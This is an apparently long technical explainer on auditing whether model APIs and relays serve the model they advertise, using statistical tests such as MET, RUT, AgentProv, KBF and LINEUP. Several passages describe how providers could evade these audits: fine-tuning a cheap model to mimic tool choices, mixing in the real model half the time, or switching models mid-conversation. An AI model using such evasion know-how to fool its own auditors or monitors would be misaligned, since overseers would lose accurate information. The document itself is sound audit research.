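The auditor still needs a threshold for how far from zero the statistic can be. A permutation test provides one by pooling all the replies, splitting them at random into two groups and recomputing the statistic, hundreds of times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

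With ten replies per passage, MET had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization (compressing the weights to lower precision) or adding a watermark. It caught every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models and flagged 11, at under a dollar per test. They accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights but made no allowance for hidden prompts, so some of the 11 may have been flagged because the provider had added one.

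MET's weakness is that it compares characters by position, so adding a space before "refund" leaves none of its letters matching the original. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that MET rejected a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and when they restored it, the rejection rate fell to 21%. A system prompt that makes a model open with "I'm so sorry" also shifts every later character.

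### Ranking each reply against a local copy

Zhu and colleagues propose the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which measures how typical each reply is of the claimed model rather than comparing characters. The auditor needs a local copy of that model, so RUT only works for models with downloadable weights.

For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the suspect endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The auditor then uses the local copy to rank every token in all 101 replies by how likely it was at that position, with rank 1 for the most likely token in the vocabulary. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply full of unlikely tokens scores high.

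The auditor then finds where the suspect's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a fraction r between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the suspect runs the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Over n prompts the values should therefore spread out evenly, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from doing so:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

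where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. A large ω² leads to rejection.

RUT was much less sensitive to the missing space than MET, rejecting the Mistral endpoint in only 19% of trials. But it does detect hidden prompts, as Zhu and colleagues intended. They count an added prompt as a deviation worth catching, along with quantization and fine-tuning, because a provider could use one to switch off a model's safety training. When they added such prompts to two models, RUT detected all six combinations of prompt and model more reliably than MET did. The local copy scores each reply without the extra instructions, so it assigns a low probability to words that follow naturally from them.

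When a hidden system prompt causes a test to reject the claimed model, the rejection is a false positive if the buyer only wants to know which model is running. But a buyer who paid for an unmodified model has a legitimate complaint about the undisclosed prompt.

### The same weights with a different system message

In *AgentProv*, a 2026 paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Wang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany measured how much of this noise each test picks up. They changed only the system message on five small open models and compared each model with itself running without one, so every rejection of the model's identity was a false positive. The three messages were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

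| Test | Single space | Short prompt | 50-token prompt | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| RUT | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| LLMmap, adapted | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

MET rejected three of the five models when the added system prompt was a single space. The space itself may not be the cause, since adding a system message also adds formatting markers and, in some models, replaces a default instruction. Either way, MET can reject an honest provider that has added nothing of substance.

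The LLMmap in this table is modified to compare the meaning of the two sets of replies, as captured by an embedding model, using the same kind of statistic as MET. The original version names a model from a list. AgentProv compares which tools the model calls and does not use the text.

The gap between MET and AgentProv is too large to dismiss, but AgentProv and the adapted LLMmap differ by only two cases. The 15 cases are five models tested three times each, so they are not independent. Even if they were, one false positive in 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 32%. The comparison may also put MET at a slight disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues collected 50 replies per passage, whereas Gao and colleagues typically used ten. A larger sample makes a test more sensitive to small differences, including harmless ones.

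The models were also tiny, with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the longest prompt was far shorter than a working agent's, so the experiment doesn't show how the tests would behave on a frontier model under several thousand tokens of instructions. In a follow-up somewhat closer to a real deployment, Wang and colleagues tested two other prompts on six models, two of them larger at 7 and 8 billion parameters. With a general safety policy, AgentProv wrongly rejected none of the six, MET four and RUT all six. With a prompt from an agent framework, which told the model to make one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools, AgentProv wrongly rejected two of the six, while MET and RUT did no better than with the safety policy. The agent-framework prompt is more relevant to anyone auditing an agent, so AgentProv's false-positive rate of one in three with that prompt is a better warning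 than the 7% in the paper's abstract.

### How AgentProv compares tool choices

AgentProv gives the model a request and several tools that would all do the job. In one example, the request is "Schedule a team sync for Thursday at 2pm", and the four tools, create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event, have identical descriptions. Another request is to send a short greeting, with a choice of Gmail, Outlook and a generic mail tool. Wang and colleagues call each request and its set of tools a template, and use 20 templates in a standard audit.

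The model answers each template 50 times at temperature 0.7. The order of the tools changes between attempts so that a tendency to pick the first tool doesn't look like a preference for a particular name. The tool descriptions have the same length and structure, and the requests don't name a product. The auditor records only the name of the tool called, with answering without a tool and producing a malformed call counted as two further options.

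Each attempt becomes a one-hot row, with a one in the column for that template and choice and zeros everywhere else. Averaging all 1,000 rows gives the endpoint's fingerprint, a list of how often it made each choice. The test statistic T is the squared distance between the two fingerprints, which is the sum of the squared differences between their columns.

Suppose that on one template the reference chooses three tools 30, 15 and 5 times, and the suspect chooses them 20, 20 and 10 times. As shares of 50, these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 against 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The squared distance for this template is

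(0.2)² + (−0.1)² + (−0.1)² = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06.

Each template has one twentieth of the weight in the full fingerprint, so each difference is divided by 20 and each squared difference by 400. The template therefore adds 0.06/400 = 0.00015 to T.

To interpret that number, the auditor needs to know what chance would produce. AgentProv uses a permutation test, like MET, but shuffles the answers only within each template, so calendar choices are never mixed with email choices. It does this 1,000 times and rejects if the real T is above the 95th percentile of the shuffled values. In the example, the shuffled distance on that template would average about 0.024 and reach 0.06 roughly one time in ten. A gap of 0.06 on one template would therefore be weak evidence, but the same gap on all twenty would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

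Because T is a sum over templates, the auditor can also see which templates caused a rejection. If most of the distance comes from malformed calls, a formatting instruction is a likely cause. This happened with the one false positive in the first prompt experiment, where the longer prompt changed how Gemma-3-1B formatted its calls.

AgentProv needs an endpoint that accepts tool definitions. The kettle shop can run AgentProv on the relay, but Maria can't run it on Ada because customers can't choose Ada's tools.

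### Why models prefer different tools

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for such preferences. It tested whether seven models treat competing software providers fairly, using ten groups of five services and 100 requests per group. The services in each group were interchangeable and did the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation. The models chose a service from a list, which was rotated so that each service came first once per request.

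None of the models chose evenly among the services. Depending on the model, an average of 25% to 37% of selections would have had to change to make the choices even. Models also tended to favour particular positions in the list, especially when they had no strong preference among the services. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preferences for service and the strongest for position, which shows why AgentProv has to shuffle the tools.

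Training seems to create some of these preferences. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on text about one language-detection service, the model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. But features such as the number of parameters and promotional wording explained little of the models' choices. Scrambling the tool descriptions changed those choices more than scrambling the names or parameters did, which supports AgentProv's use of matched descriptions.

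In the same study, the larger and newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly chose the same services, so the differences that AgentProv depends on may be small among the models people pay most for. Rewording the system prompt for GPT-3.5 barely changed its choices in some groups but changed them radically in others. That prompt was an instruction about how to choose tools, which a hidden customer-service prompt usually isn't, but the result still shows that instructions can affect tool choice.

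Wang and colleagues attribute the fingerprint to tool names that models saw in training, but their results suggest that names are only part of the cause. When they replaced every tool name with a random string, or paraphrased every description, AgentProv still distinguished the models in all 66 pairs drawn from twelve and matched each model with itself. Any stable habit contributes to the fingerprint, including how often a model declines to use a tool.

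### Telling known models apart

The three main tests, AgentProv, MET and RUT, all work when there is no hidden prompt. Wang and colleagues ran them on all 630 pairs of 36 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and each test detected a difference in every pair. When they compared each model with itself, AgentProv and MET made no errors, and RUT wrongly reported a difference twice, about as often as expected at a 5% false-positive rate.

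AgentProv also separated all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.6-sol, and correctly reported a match when each model was compared with itself. A full audit takes 1,000 requests per endpoint and costs well under a dollar at typical prices. With ten templates instead of 20, AgentProv still separated 99.84% of the 630 pairs. With all 20 templates but only five answers per template, it separated only 66%, so an auditor who needs to save money should reduce the number of templates before the number of answers per template.

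The size of T indicates which models are related. In seven of eight families with several members, models were two to three times closer to their relatives than to outsiders. The exception was Hermes, whose models are fine-tuned from different base models. Each was closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models, so distance alone may not help AgentProv much in telling a fine-tuned model from its original. Training for long reasoning had a much bigger effect. A "thinking" version of Qwen3-4B was about 14 times farther from the other Qwen3 models than they were from one another.

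All three tests accepted 8-bit quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At 4 bits, MET and RUT rejected both models, while AgentProv rejected only Llama-3.1-8B. Tool choices are therefore an unreliable way to detect 4-bit weights, which matters to a buyer who considers them a breach of contract.

The measured differences between closed models are small. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differed by a T of about 0.000067, which is a tenth of the usual distance between related small open models and less than half of what the single template in the worked example contributes. If those runs used the standard 20 templates, this difference is equivalent to about six answers out of fifty changing on one template. The test can detect such a small difference because these models nearly always repeat the same choice. A hidden prompt that changed a handful of choices could therefore make the same model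 look like a different one, and nobody has run the prompt experiment on models of this class.

### Nine live endpoints and a count of hidden tokens

The results of a test on live services can't be checked directly, because providers don't disclose what they run. Wang and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by comparing reported token counts with expected ones. If a provider consistently reports more input tokens than the model's official message format would produce, it has probably added something to the input.

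This check was run on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. The auditor sends a few very short messages, three times each at temperature zero, and subtracts the expected token count from the reported one. The check depends on the reported count coming from the model's own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* documentation confirms.

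The 44% of endpoints with mismatched token counts overstates how common hidden prompts are, because only nine endpoints reported a constant surplus. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, three others were between 6 and 12, and five were a single token. A one-token surplus is more likely to come from a formatting difference than from a system prompt. A dishonest relay can also defeat the check by reporting a false count.

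Wang and colleagues then compared nine endpoints with local copies of the advertised models.

| Endpoint | Extra tokens | MET | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
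| Llama-3.1-8B | None | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Qwen3-8B | None | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Mistral-Nemo | None | Reject | Reject | Reject |

MET accepted one endpoint, RUT two and AgentProv seven. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the text-based tests were reacting to hidden prompts. That is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly, because MET rejected three of the four endpoints without extra tokens as well as all five with them. Something other than hidden prompts must have caused some of its rejections, possibly numerical precision or another serving choice. It is equally possible that MET was right about some of these endpoints and AgentProv missed a real change.

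Agreement between the tests is more informative. All three rejected Mistral-Nemo, but its token count was normal, so a hidden prompt probably didn't cause the rejections. It is reasonable to suspect that the provider served a different version or a heavily compressed one. All three tests also rejected Llama-3.2-3B, but the 25 extra tokens might explain those rejections.

Wang and colleagues also bought access to the nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter and from OpenAI directly, and AgentProv accepted all nine matches. This is evidence that an ordinary reseller doesn't trigger false alarms, although OpenRouter's internal set-up is also hidden. They didn't test AgentProv on the cheap relays where earlier studies found problems.

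### Imitation and partial substitution

A provider that expects an audit could instruct its cheap model to choose tools as the expensive one would. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini posing as GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini posing as GPT-5.4. The first prompt told the smaller model which model to imitate. Later prompts added a summary of that model's tool choices, then examples of its actual choices on other templates. AgentProv rejected the false identity every time, and the two prompts with the most information moved the smaller models' tool choices farther from those of the models they were imitating.

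Fine-tuning worked better for the provider. After Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to copy the tool choices of Qwen2.5-7B on 48 templates, AgentProv accepted it as the larger model on those templates. AgentProv rejected the small model on 12 templates that were not in its training data (p = 0.013). This result covers only one pair of models and the margin is modest, but it gives auditors a good reason to write new templates and keep them private.

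A simpler way to evade detection is to serve the real model some of the time. AgentProv still rejected the GPT-4o endpoint when 40% of requests went to the real model, but accepted it at 50%. For GPT-5.4, it rejected the endpoint at 30% and accepted it at 40%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this limits how much a provider can gain by cheating, but the limit is weak because a provider could send half of all requests to a cheaper model and still pass.

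The squared distance makes small amounts of substitution hard to detect. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, every difference in the fingerprint shrinks to a tenth and its square to a hundredth, while random noise in T is inversely proportional to the number of requests. Detecting 10% substitution for GPT-4o, rather than the 60% that AgentProv could just detect, would therefore take about 36 times as many requests, or about 36,000.

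### Allowing for honest variation in the threshold

Another remedy is to keep using text but make the test less strict. The auditor runs the claimed model under many configurations that an honest provider might use, and flags an endpoint only if it looks unlike all of them. This reduces the test's statistical power. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) calibrated MET and RUT this way and looked for endpoints that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, neither test caught any. MET also failed with its more usual ten replies per prompt, even when a quarter of the requests went to another model.

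Their own method is designed for partial substitution. It assumes that a provider's settings shift all the replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that look odd by themselves. A local copy of the claimed model scores each reply by

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²,

where s is how surprising each token was, H is how surprising the model would expect it to be, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over the tokens of the reply. The method picks the single temperature that brings the z values closest to balancing out at zero, which absorbs most of any general shift. Then it counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with the highest threshold that any of 16 to 19 honest configurations requires.

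With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time in the four main comparisons. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% at 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues judged honest based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. But it almost never detected an earlier Qwen release served from the developer's own platform when the replies were long.

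A threshold set using honest configurations doesn't solve the problem of hidden system prompts, because it covers only the kinds of prompt that the auditor included. Here, the honest configurations included just one default system prompt. One provider documents that it adds its own prompt, and the method flagged that endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. If a provider will disclose its prompt, the auditor can run the reference model with the same prompt, which is a better solution than any adjustment to the statistics.

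Short answers are a compromise between free text and tool calls. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost less than five cents. Their way of combining the questions lets one large difference outweigh several small ones. This helps when only one question separates two models, but one prompt-sensitive question can also cause the audit to reject an endpoint that serves the claimed model. They found that configuration changes could cause rejections even when the model stayed the same, and that the effect varied a lot between models.

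Some harmless changes are easier for a test to tolerate. Zhang and colleagues' random-string method, which is meant to estimate how much traffic goes to another model, flagged a small temperature change only 8% of the time. It estimated the share of substituted traffic at 0.04 after the temperature change and 0.53 after a real substitution. Temperature changes how varied a model's answers are but gives it no new instructions, so this result doesn't show that the method can tolerate a hidden system prompt.

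Miao and colleagues note that a test based only on replies can't tell a substituted model from a hidden wrapper, added retrieval or extra tools. AgentProv reduces this problem by measuring something that prompts affect less often. The shop can strengthen a rejection by checking the token count, looking at which templates caused the rejection and asking the provider about its instructions. How likely a flagged provider is to have cheated also depends on how common cheating is.

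All of these tests need a trusted reference. RUT and API-TAIL need the actual weights, while MET, AgentProv and the multiple-choice test can use the developer's own service. Even an official service can change without notice. While collecting data for *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's tool choices varied unusually between runs. They had used a general endpoint that always serves the latest version, and DeepSeek had updated the model partway through. An auditor using a stored reference from before that update could have accused an honest reseller, so it is safer to sample the reference and the service being tested on the same day.

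## Allowing for retrieved text, tool results and earlier turns

Sampling the reference model on the same day as the suspect protects an auditor against model updates. It doesn't correct for differences in context, for example when the reference model answered in an empty conversation and the suspect's context contained a help page, two tool results and ten earlier messages. Text in the context can affect a reply in three ways.

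The most obvious effect of context is copying, as in Ada's sentence about goods damaged in transit. A model can also write its own sentences but imitate the tone, length or layout of the text it has just read. And the context can change what the model says. If the order record had shown that Maria's kettle arrived two months ago, almost any model would have refused the refund.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared the answers of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku to health questions with and without one retrieved document. A helpful document clearly raised the share of correct answers, and documents written to mislead produced the lowest share. The study didn't test whether the models could be identified from their answers, but if all three models follow the same document, their answers are less useful for telling them apart.

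### Naming a model from ordinary text

A reader of saved conversations needs a classifier that recognises a model's ordinary writing. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 11,000 replies from each. They took a text-embedding model with a final layer that picks one of the five names, fine-tuned it on 10,000 replies per chat model, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Related models were harder to separate, with 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5.

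To find out which features mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% |
| Layout only, with every word replaced by a marker | 73.1% |
| Replies paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Replies summarised by another model | 58.1% |

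The classifier seems to rely on word choice for much of its accuracy, which stays near 89% even when the words are in random order. Copied passages therefore interfere directly with identification, because they add another writer's words to the count. If the model imitates the text it was given, its vocabulary and layout can both change. When a document determines the content of a reply, it removes differences in emphasis and detail that probably help the classifier recognise paraphrased replies.

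The way a model refers to supplied text can also identify it. Claude's characteristic phrases in this test included "according to the text" and "based on the text", which GPT-4o used less. An observer who removes everything connected with a retrieved document may lose this evidence.

The accuracy figures come from favourable conditions, because each classifier had trained on replies altered in the same way as the test replies. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on less familiar text, with the easier goal of naming one of five model families. The method was right 99.6% of the time on familiar subjects and model versions. Accuracy fell to 95.0% when the subject changed and a system prompt gave the model a persona, to 72.0% with newer versions of the same families, and to 65.3% with all these changes together. An out-of-date reference therefore reduced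 accuracy much more than a new subject and persona did. But the models wrote freely from prompts such as a news headline and had no long document to copy from.

Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, did better, scoring 84.3% on newer versions and 74.3% when both changed. It adapts one language model separately to each family's writing and compares the probabilities that the adapted versions assign to each token of the unknown text. A cap on each token's contribution prevents a few unusual words from deciding the result. The cap might also limit the effect of copied product names and order numbers, although Ko and colleagues didn't test this.

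### Replies built from supplied material

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, come closest to measuring how well a model can be identified when it works from documents. They trained a classifier on eight models' replies to general prompts, then tested it on five kinds of task with 40 prompts each. It identified the right model for 95% of replies giving advice, 88% of creative pieces and 85% of explanations. Accuracy fell to 39% when the models had to combine four supplied notes and to 36% when they had to rewrite a supplied passage, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

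The average for combining notes covers large differences between models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies and 90% of Llama-4 Maverick's, but only 21% on average for the other six models. The two high scores may be partly due to the classifier choosing those names whenever it was unsure. If so, a verdict of "Claude Haiku" on a summary of documents would be weak evidence, even though the classifier recognised every reply that Claude Haiku wrote in this test.

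The experiment changed the task as well as the supplied text, so it can't show how much of the fall came from copying. A model can choose its examples and structure when it writes an explanation, but not when it rewrites a text, even if it copies nothing.

Modarres and colleagues recovered part of the loss by removing what the models' replies had in common. They converted each reply into an embedding, e, and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' replies to the same prompt:

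e′ = e − (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈)/8.

The remainder describes how one reply differs from the others. Accuracy using embeddings rose from 26% to 53% for combined notes and from 30% to 49% for rewritten passages. The paper treats this as a diagnostic because it requires a reply from every candidate to the same prompt. A developer with the full context of a suspicious reply could get those replies by sending the context to each candidate. That would cost more than running a classifier, and nobody has tested it on an agent.

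### When one model continues another's conversation

Earlier messages are the only part of the context that a researcher has varied separately. Tian studied a relay that serves the advertised model for the first four turns of a conversation and a cheaper one afterwards. Every request resends the whole conversation, so the later turns cost the most, which gives a dishonest relay good reason to switch models partway through. In eight-turn conversations, the last four turns contained 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

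Tian started 200 conversations from real user requests and wrote the later user messages in advance, so that every model received the same ones. A classifier of the type Sun and colleagues used then scored the substitute's first reply after the switch. The table shows how often the classifier correctly rejected these replies, at a threshold that wrongly rejected the advertised model's own replies 6% to 12% of the time.

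| Advertised model and substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After the switch | After the switch, with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% | 96% |
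| GPT-6.1 Sol, MiniMax M3 | 68% | 45% | 57% |

The loss was much larger for conversations that Sonnet had started, so figures for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. A simpler classifier based on word and character counts lost more. Its rate of detecting DeepSeek in Sonnet's place fell from 87% before the switch to 45% after it.

For the last column, Tian retrained the classifier with examples of conversations in which one model had taken over from another. This helped with DeepSeek, did little for Haiku, and made no difference for MiniMax in Sonnet's conversations. MiniMax was not among the models the classifier had been trained to recognize. An auditor would have to guess the substitute model in advance to benefit much from this retraining.

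### Why style is the likely cause

To find the cause, Tian then changed the earlier assistant messages but kept the user's latest request the same. Across ten pairs of models, taking over a conversation added 6.5 to the classifier's log-odds that the advertised model wrote the reply, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700.

When a third model paraphrased the earlier messages, this shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the paraphrasing. The paraphrases kept largely the same information, so much of the effect must have come from how the messages were written. Removing markdown, such as headings and bold text, accounted for 63% of the shift when the substitute came from the same company as the advertised model, but only 23% for open models that Tian ran locally.

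For those local substitutes, rewriting the history in the substitute's own style also reduced the shift, by 3.6. This result is ambiguous, because a model may continue its own kind of text more naturally. In a better test, an unrelated third model rewrote the history in its own style. The substitute's replies then moved towards that third model, with the odds rising about sevenfold. Two people checked a sample of the rewrites and found that 6% to 18% had lost important content. After Tian applied a stricter filter, the odds still rose about threefold.

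Verbatim copying could have produced the same pattern, so Tian checked for it in DeepSeek's replies. Only 1.3% of the 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) also appeared in the history, and masking them left the shift unchanged. This rules out long copied passages as the cause of DeepSeek's shift, but not the reuse of short phrases, which is hard to separate from style.

The evidence for imitation is good but incomplete. Tian also planned to vary content and style independently by having editor models rewrite messages, but the editors failed to produce the requested styles, so that experiment never ran. The influence varied between models. When Tian reversed the roles and had the closed models continue a local model's conversation, Sonnet's log-odds moved by 4.0 and Sol's by 0.2, compared with 6.8 to 12.9 for local models. With messages from real users instead of simulated ones, the shift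 remained in all four local pairs but was much smaller in two.

Imitation can last, with the shift still at 6.2 six turns after the switch. The shift also appeared when the user changed to an unrelated task, but it was smaller and mostly limited to substitutes reached through an API.

### Honest models that no longer match their reference

An auditor might try to avoid the problem by asking short test questions in the middle of a conversation. Tian did this with random-number questions and detected every substitute, before and after the switch. But the honest models' answers changed too. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones.

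The random-number test, with a threshold that rejected 5% of fresh conversations, wrongly flagged Gemma in every long conversation, MiniMax in 53%, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. The rate was 15% or less for the other four models. The LLMmap questions did worse, with false-positive rates from 35% to 100%, partly because the answers began to refer to the conversation. MET, the character-by-character comparison, rejected all nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions.

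A long conversation can therefore hide a substitute from a writing classifier and also make the official model fail a test based on short questions. Bruckner's reference answers for one-word questions came from fresh conversations, so an auditor shouldn't apply them unchanged to an agent that has been working for an hour. In Tian's tests, setting the threshold on the official model's answers after similar conversations fixed this, and the test still detected 89% to 100% of substitutes.

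### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

A model's answers about facts it barely knows seem to be less sensitive to context than its random choices. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions obscure enough that models disagree, but not so obscure that the claimed model's answer keeps changing. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 consistently gives as 126°C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a mistake that a model always repeats can identify it just as well.

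The auditor first has the official model propose obscure numerical facts in 15 fields, such as chemistry and astronomy. They ask it about each fact again under different settings and keep the facts for which all the answers agree within a set tolerance, such as 3°C for boiling points. In most cases they also drop any fact for which a small, cheap model gives the same answer. Finally, they ask the official model about the whole list once more to measure how often it disagrees with its stored answers.

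For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the list had 224 facts, and about three answers changed on the final check. That count could be low by chance, so Fang and colleagues use a 99% upper confidence bound on the rate of change, which is 4.4%. The audit counts the suspect's mismatches and rejects it if the chance of getting at least that many at a 4.4% rate is below 5%. With 224 usable answers, the suspect fails at 16 mismatches.

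Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 checks where no model had been substituted. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a model from a more expensive tier, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the same facts. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67.

Fang and colleagues also tested five models in six set-ups. Five of the set-ups had a role prompt, such as customer support, and two of those also had retrieved text. The group's method flagged none of the 30 honest trials and caught all 60 substitutions. MET wrongly flagged 29 of the honest trials and LLMmap 19. These results don't isolate the effect of retrieved text, because it never appeared without a role prompt, and MET flagged four of the five models even in the set-up that had neither.

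The questions also worked inside coding agents. Fang and colleagues put them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 through Claude Code, OpenClaw and Codex, and all four combinations they tried passed. The mismatch rate was near 5% in OpenClaw, compared with 0.45% in a Claude Code session where they told the model to answer from memory. That instruction is worth copying because an agent with web search might look up the boiling point and return the correct figure instead of the model's usual mistake, which the audit would count as a mismatch.

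Long conversations had a modest effect. In Tian's reduced version of the test, honest models failed 3% of the time after a long conversation, and 97% of substitutes failed after a switch. The wide allowance for self-disagreement kept the failure rate for honest models low. When Tian instead set the threshold from fresh conversations, an honest Gemma failed 25% of the time. The method also needs enough stable facts, and Tian found only six for OLMo-3.1-32B.

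In the field, Fang and colleagues flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven relay platforms, ten of them sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms offered Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that cheaper access is riskier, and comparing prices within a platform is better evidence of this than comparing different relays.

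### Ranking the suspect among replies to the same history

Obscure facts are no help when the auditor wants to check the replies a customer actually received. For this, Tian proposes LINEUP, which gives the reference model the same history as the suspect. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official service several times. A classifier then scores how much each reply, including the suspect's, resembles the claimed model's writing. The suspect's position in the ranking becomes a number u between 0 and 1:

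u = [L + V(E + 1)] / (m + 1),

where m is the number of reference replies, L is how many of them score lower than the suspect, E is how many tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four references, the suspect can take any of five positions, and each covers a fifth of the range. If its score is the lowest, u falls somewhere between 0 and 0.2.

When the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same model with the same history, so the suspect's reply is equally likely to take any position. A poor classifier therefore misses substitutes but doesn't raise the false-positive rate.

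One turn is rarely enough. Even if a substitute's reply always ranks last, u is below 0.05 only a quarter of the time with four references. LINEUP therefore combines turns by Fisher's method, which computes

F = −2(ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ)

for k turns. If the relay is honest, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which supplies the 5% threshold.

Suppose u is 0.1 on one turn. F is then −2 × ln 0.1 = 4.6, below the threshold of 6.0, so the auditor can't reject the claimed model. If u is 0.1 on each of four turns, F is 18.4, above the four-turn threshold of 15.5, so the auditor rejects the model. But if one of those four replies is ordinary, with a u of 0.5, F is 15.2, just below the threshold, and the auditor can't reject it.

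Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet and Sol with three substitutes for each, auditing four turns with four references per turn. LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 conversations with the genuine model and caught 81% of 240 with a substitute. Sol's substitutes had both the lowest detection rate, 57% for MiniMax, and the highest, 97% each for DeepSeek and Luna. An audit takes 16 calls to the official service, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

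Most of the benefit seems to come from matching the conditions, not from the ranking. An ordinary classifier did nearly as well when Tian set its threshold on honest conversations collected at the same time and with the same settings, detecting 77% of substitutes with 9% false positives. Auditors rarely have such a collection, and LINEUP doesn't need one. A variant that compares embeddings instead of ranks caught every substitute with 5% false positives, but Tian added that analysis after seeing the main results.

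LINEUP is less effective against a relay that switches models only some of the time. In tests on local models with eight references per turn, it detected the switching in about 35% of conversations after eight turns when the relay replaced a quarter of the replies, and in 78% when the relay replaced half.

The auditor has to know the full history and use the same sampling settings and reasoning effort as the relay. Tian also advises collecting the references in the same minute as the audited reply. In an earlier run with references two to four days old, LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. This is weak evidence that the delay caused the rejections, since a test with a true 5% error rate would reject three or more about 12% of the time, but sampling promptly takes no extra effort.

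### Extending the method to documents and tool results

Tian varied earlier assistant messages, not documents or tool results. In one pilot with a 2,000-token agent prompt and five tool definitions, LINEUP worked about as well as before, but the tools never ran and only 1% of replies tried to call one. Siposova's test of working agents changed tools and retrieval along with everything else. No published study seems to vary retrieved text or tool results alone and measure the effect on identifying the model, so applying these findings to documents is an inference.

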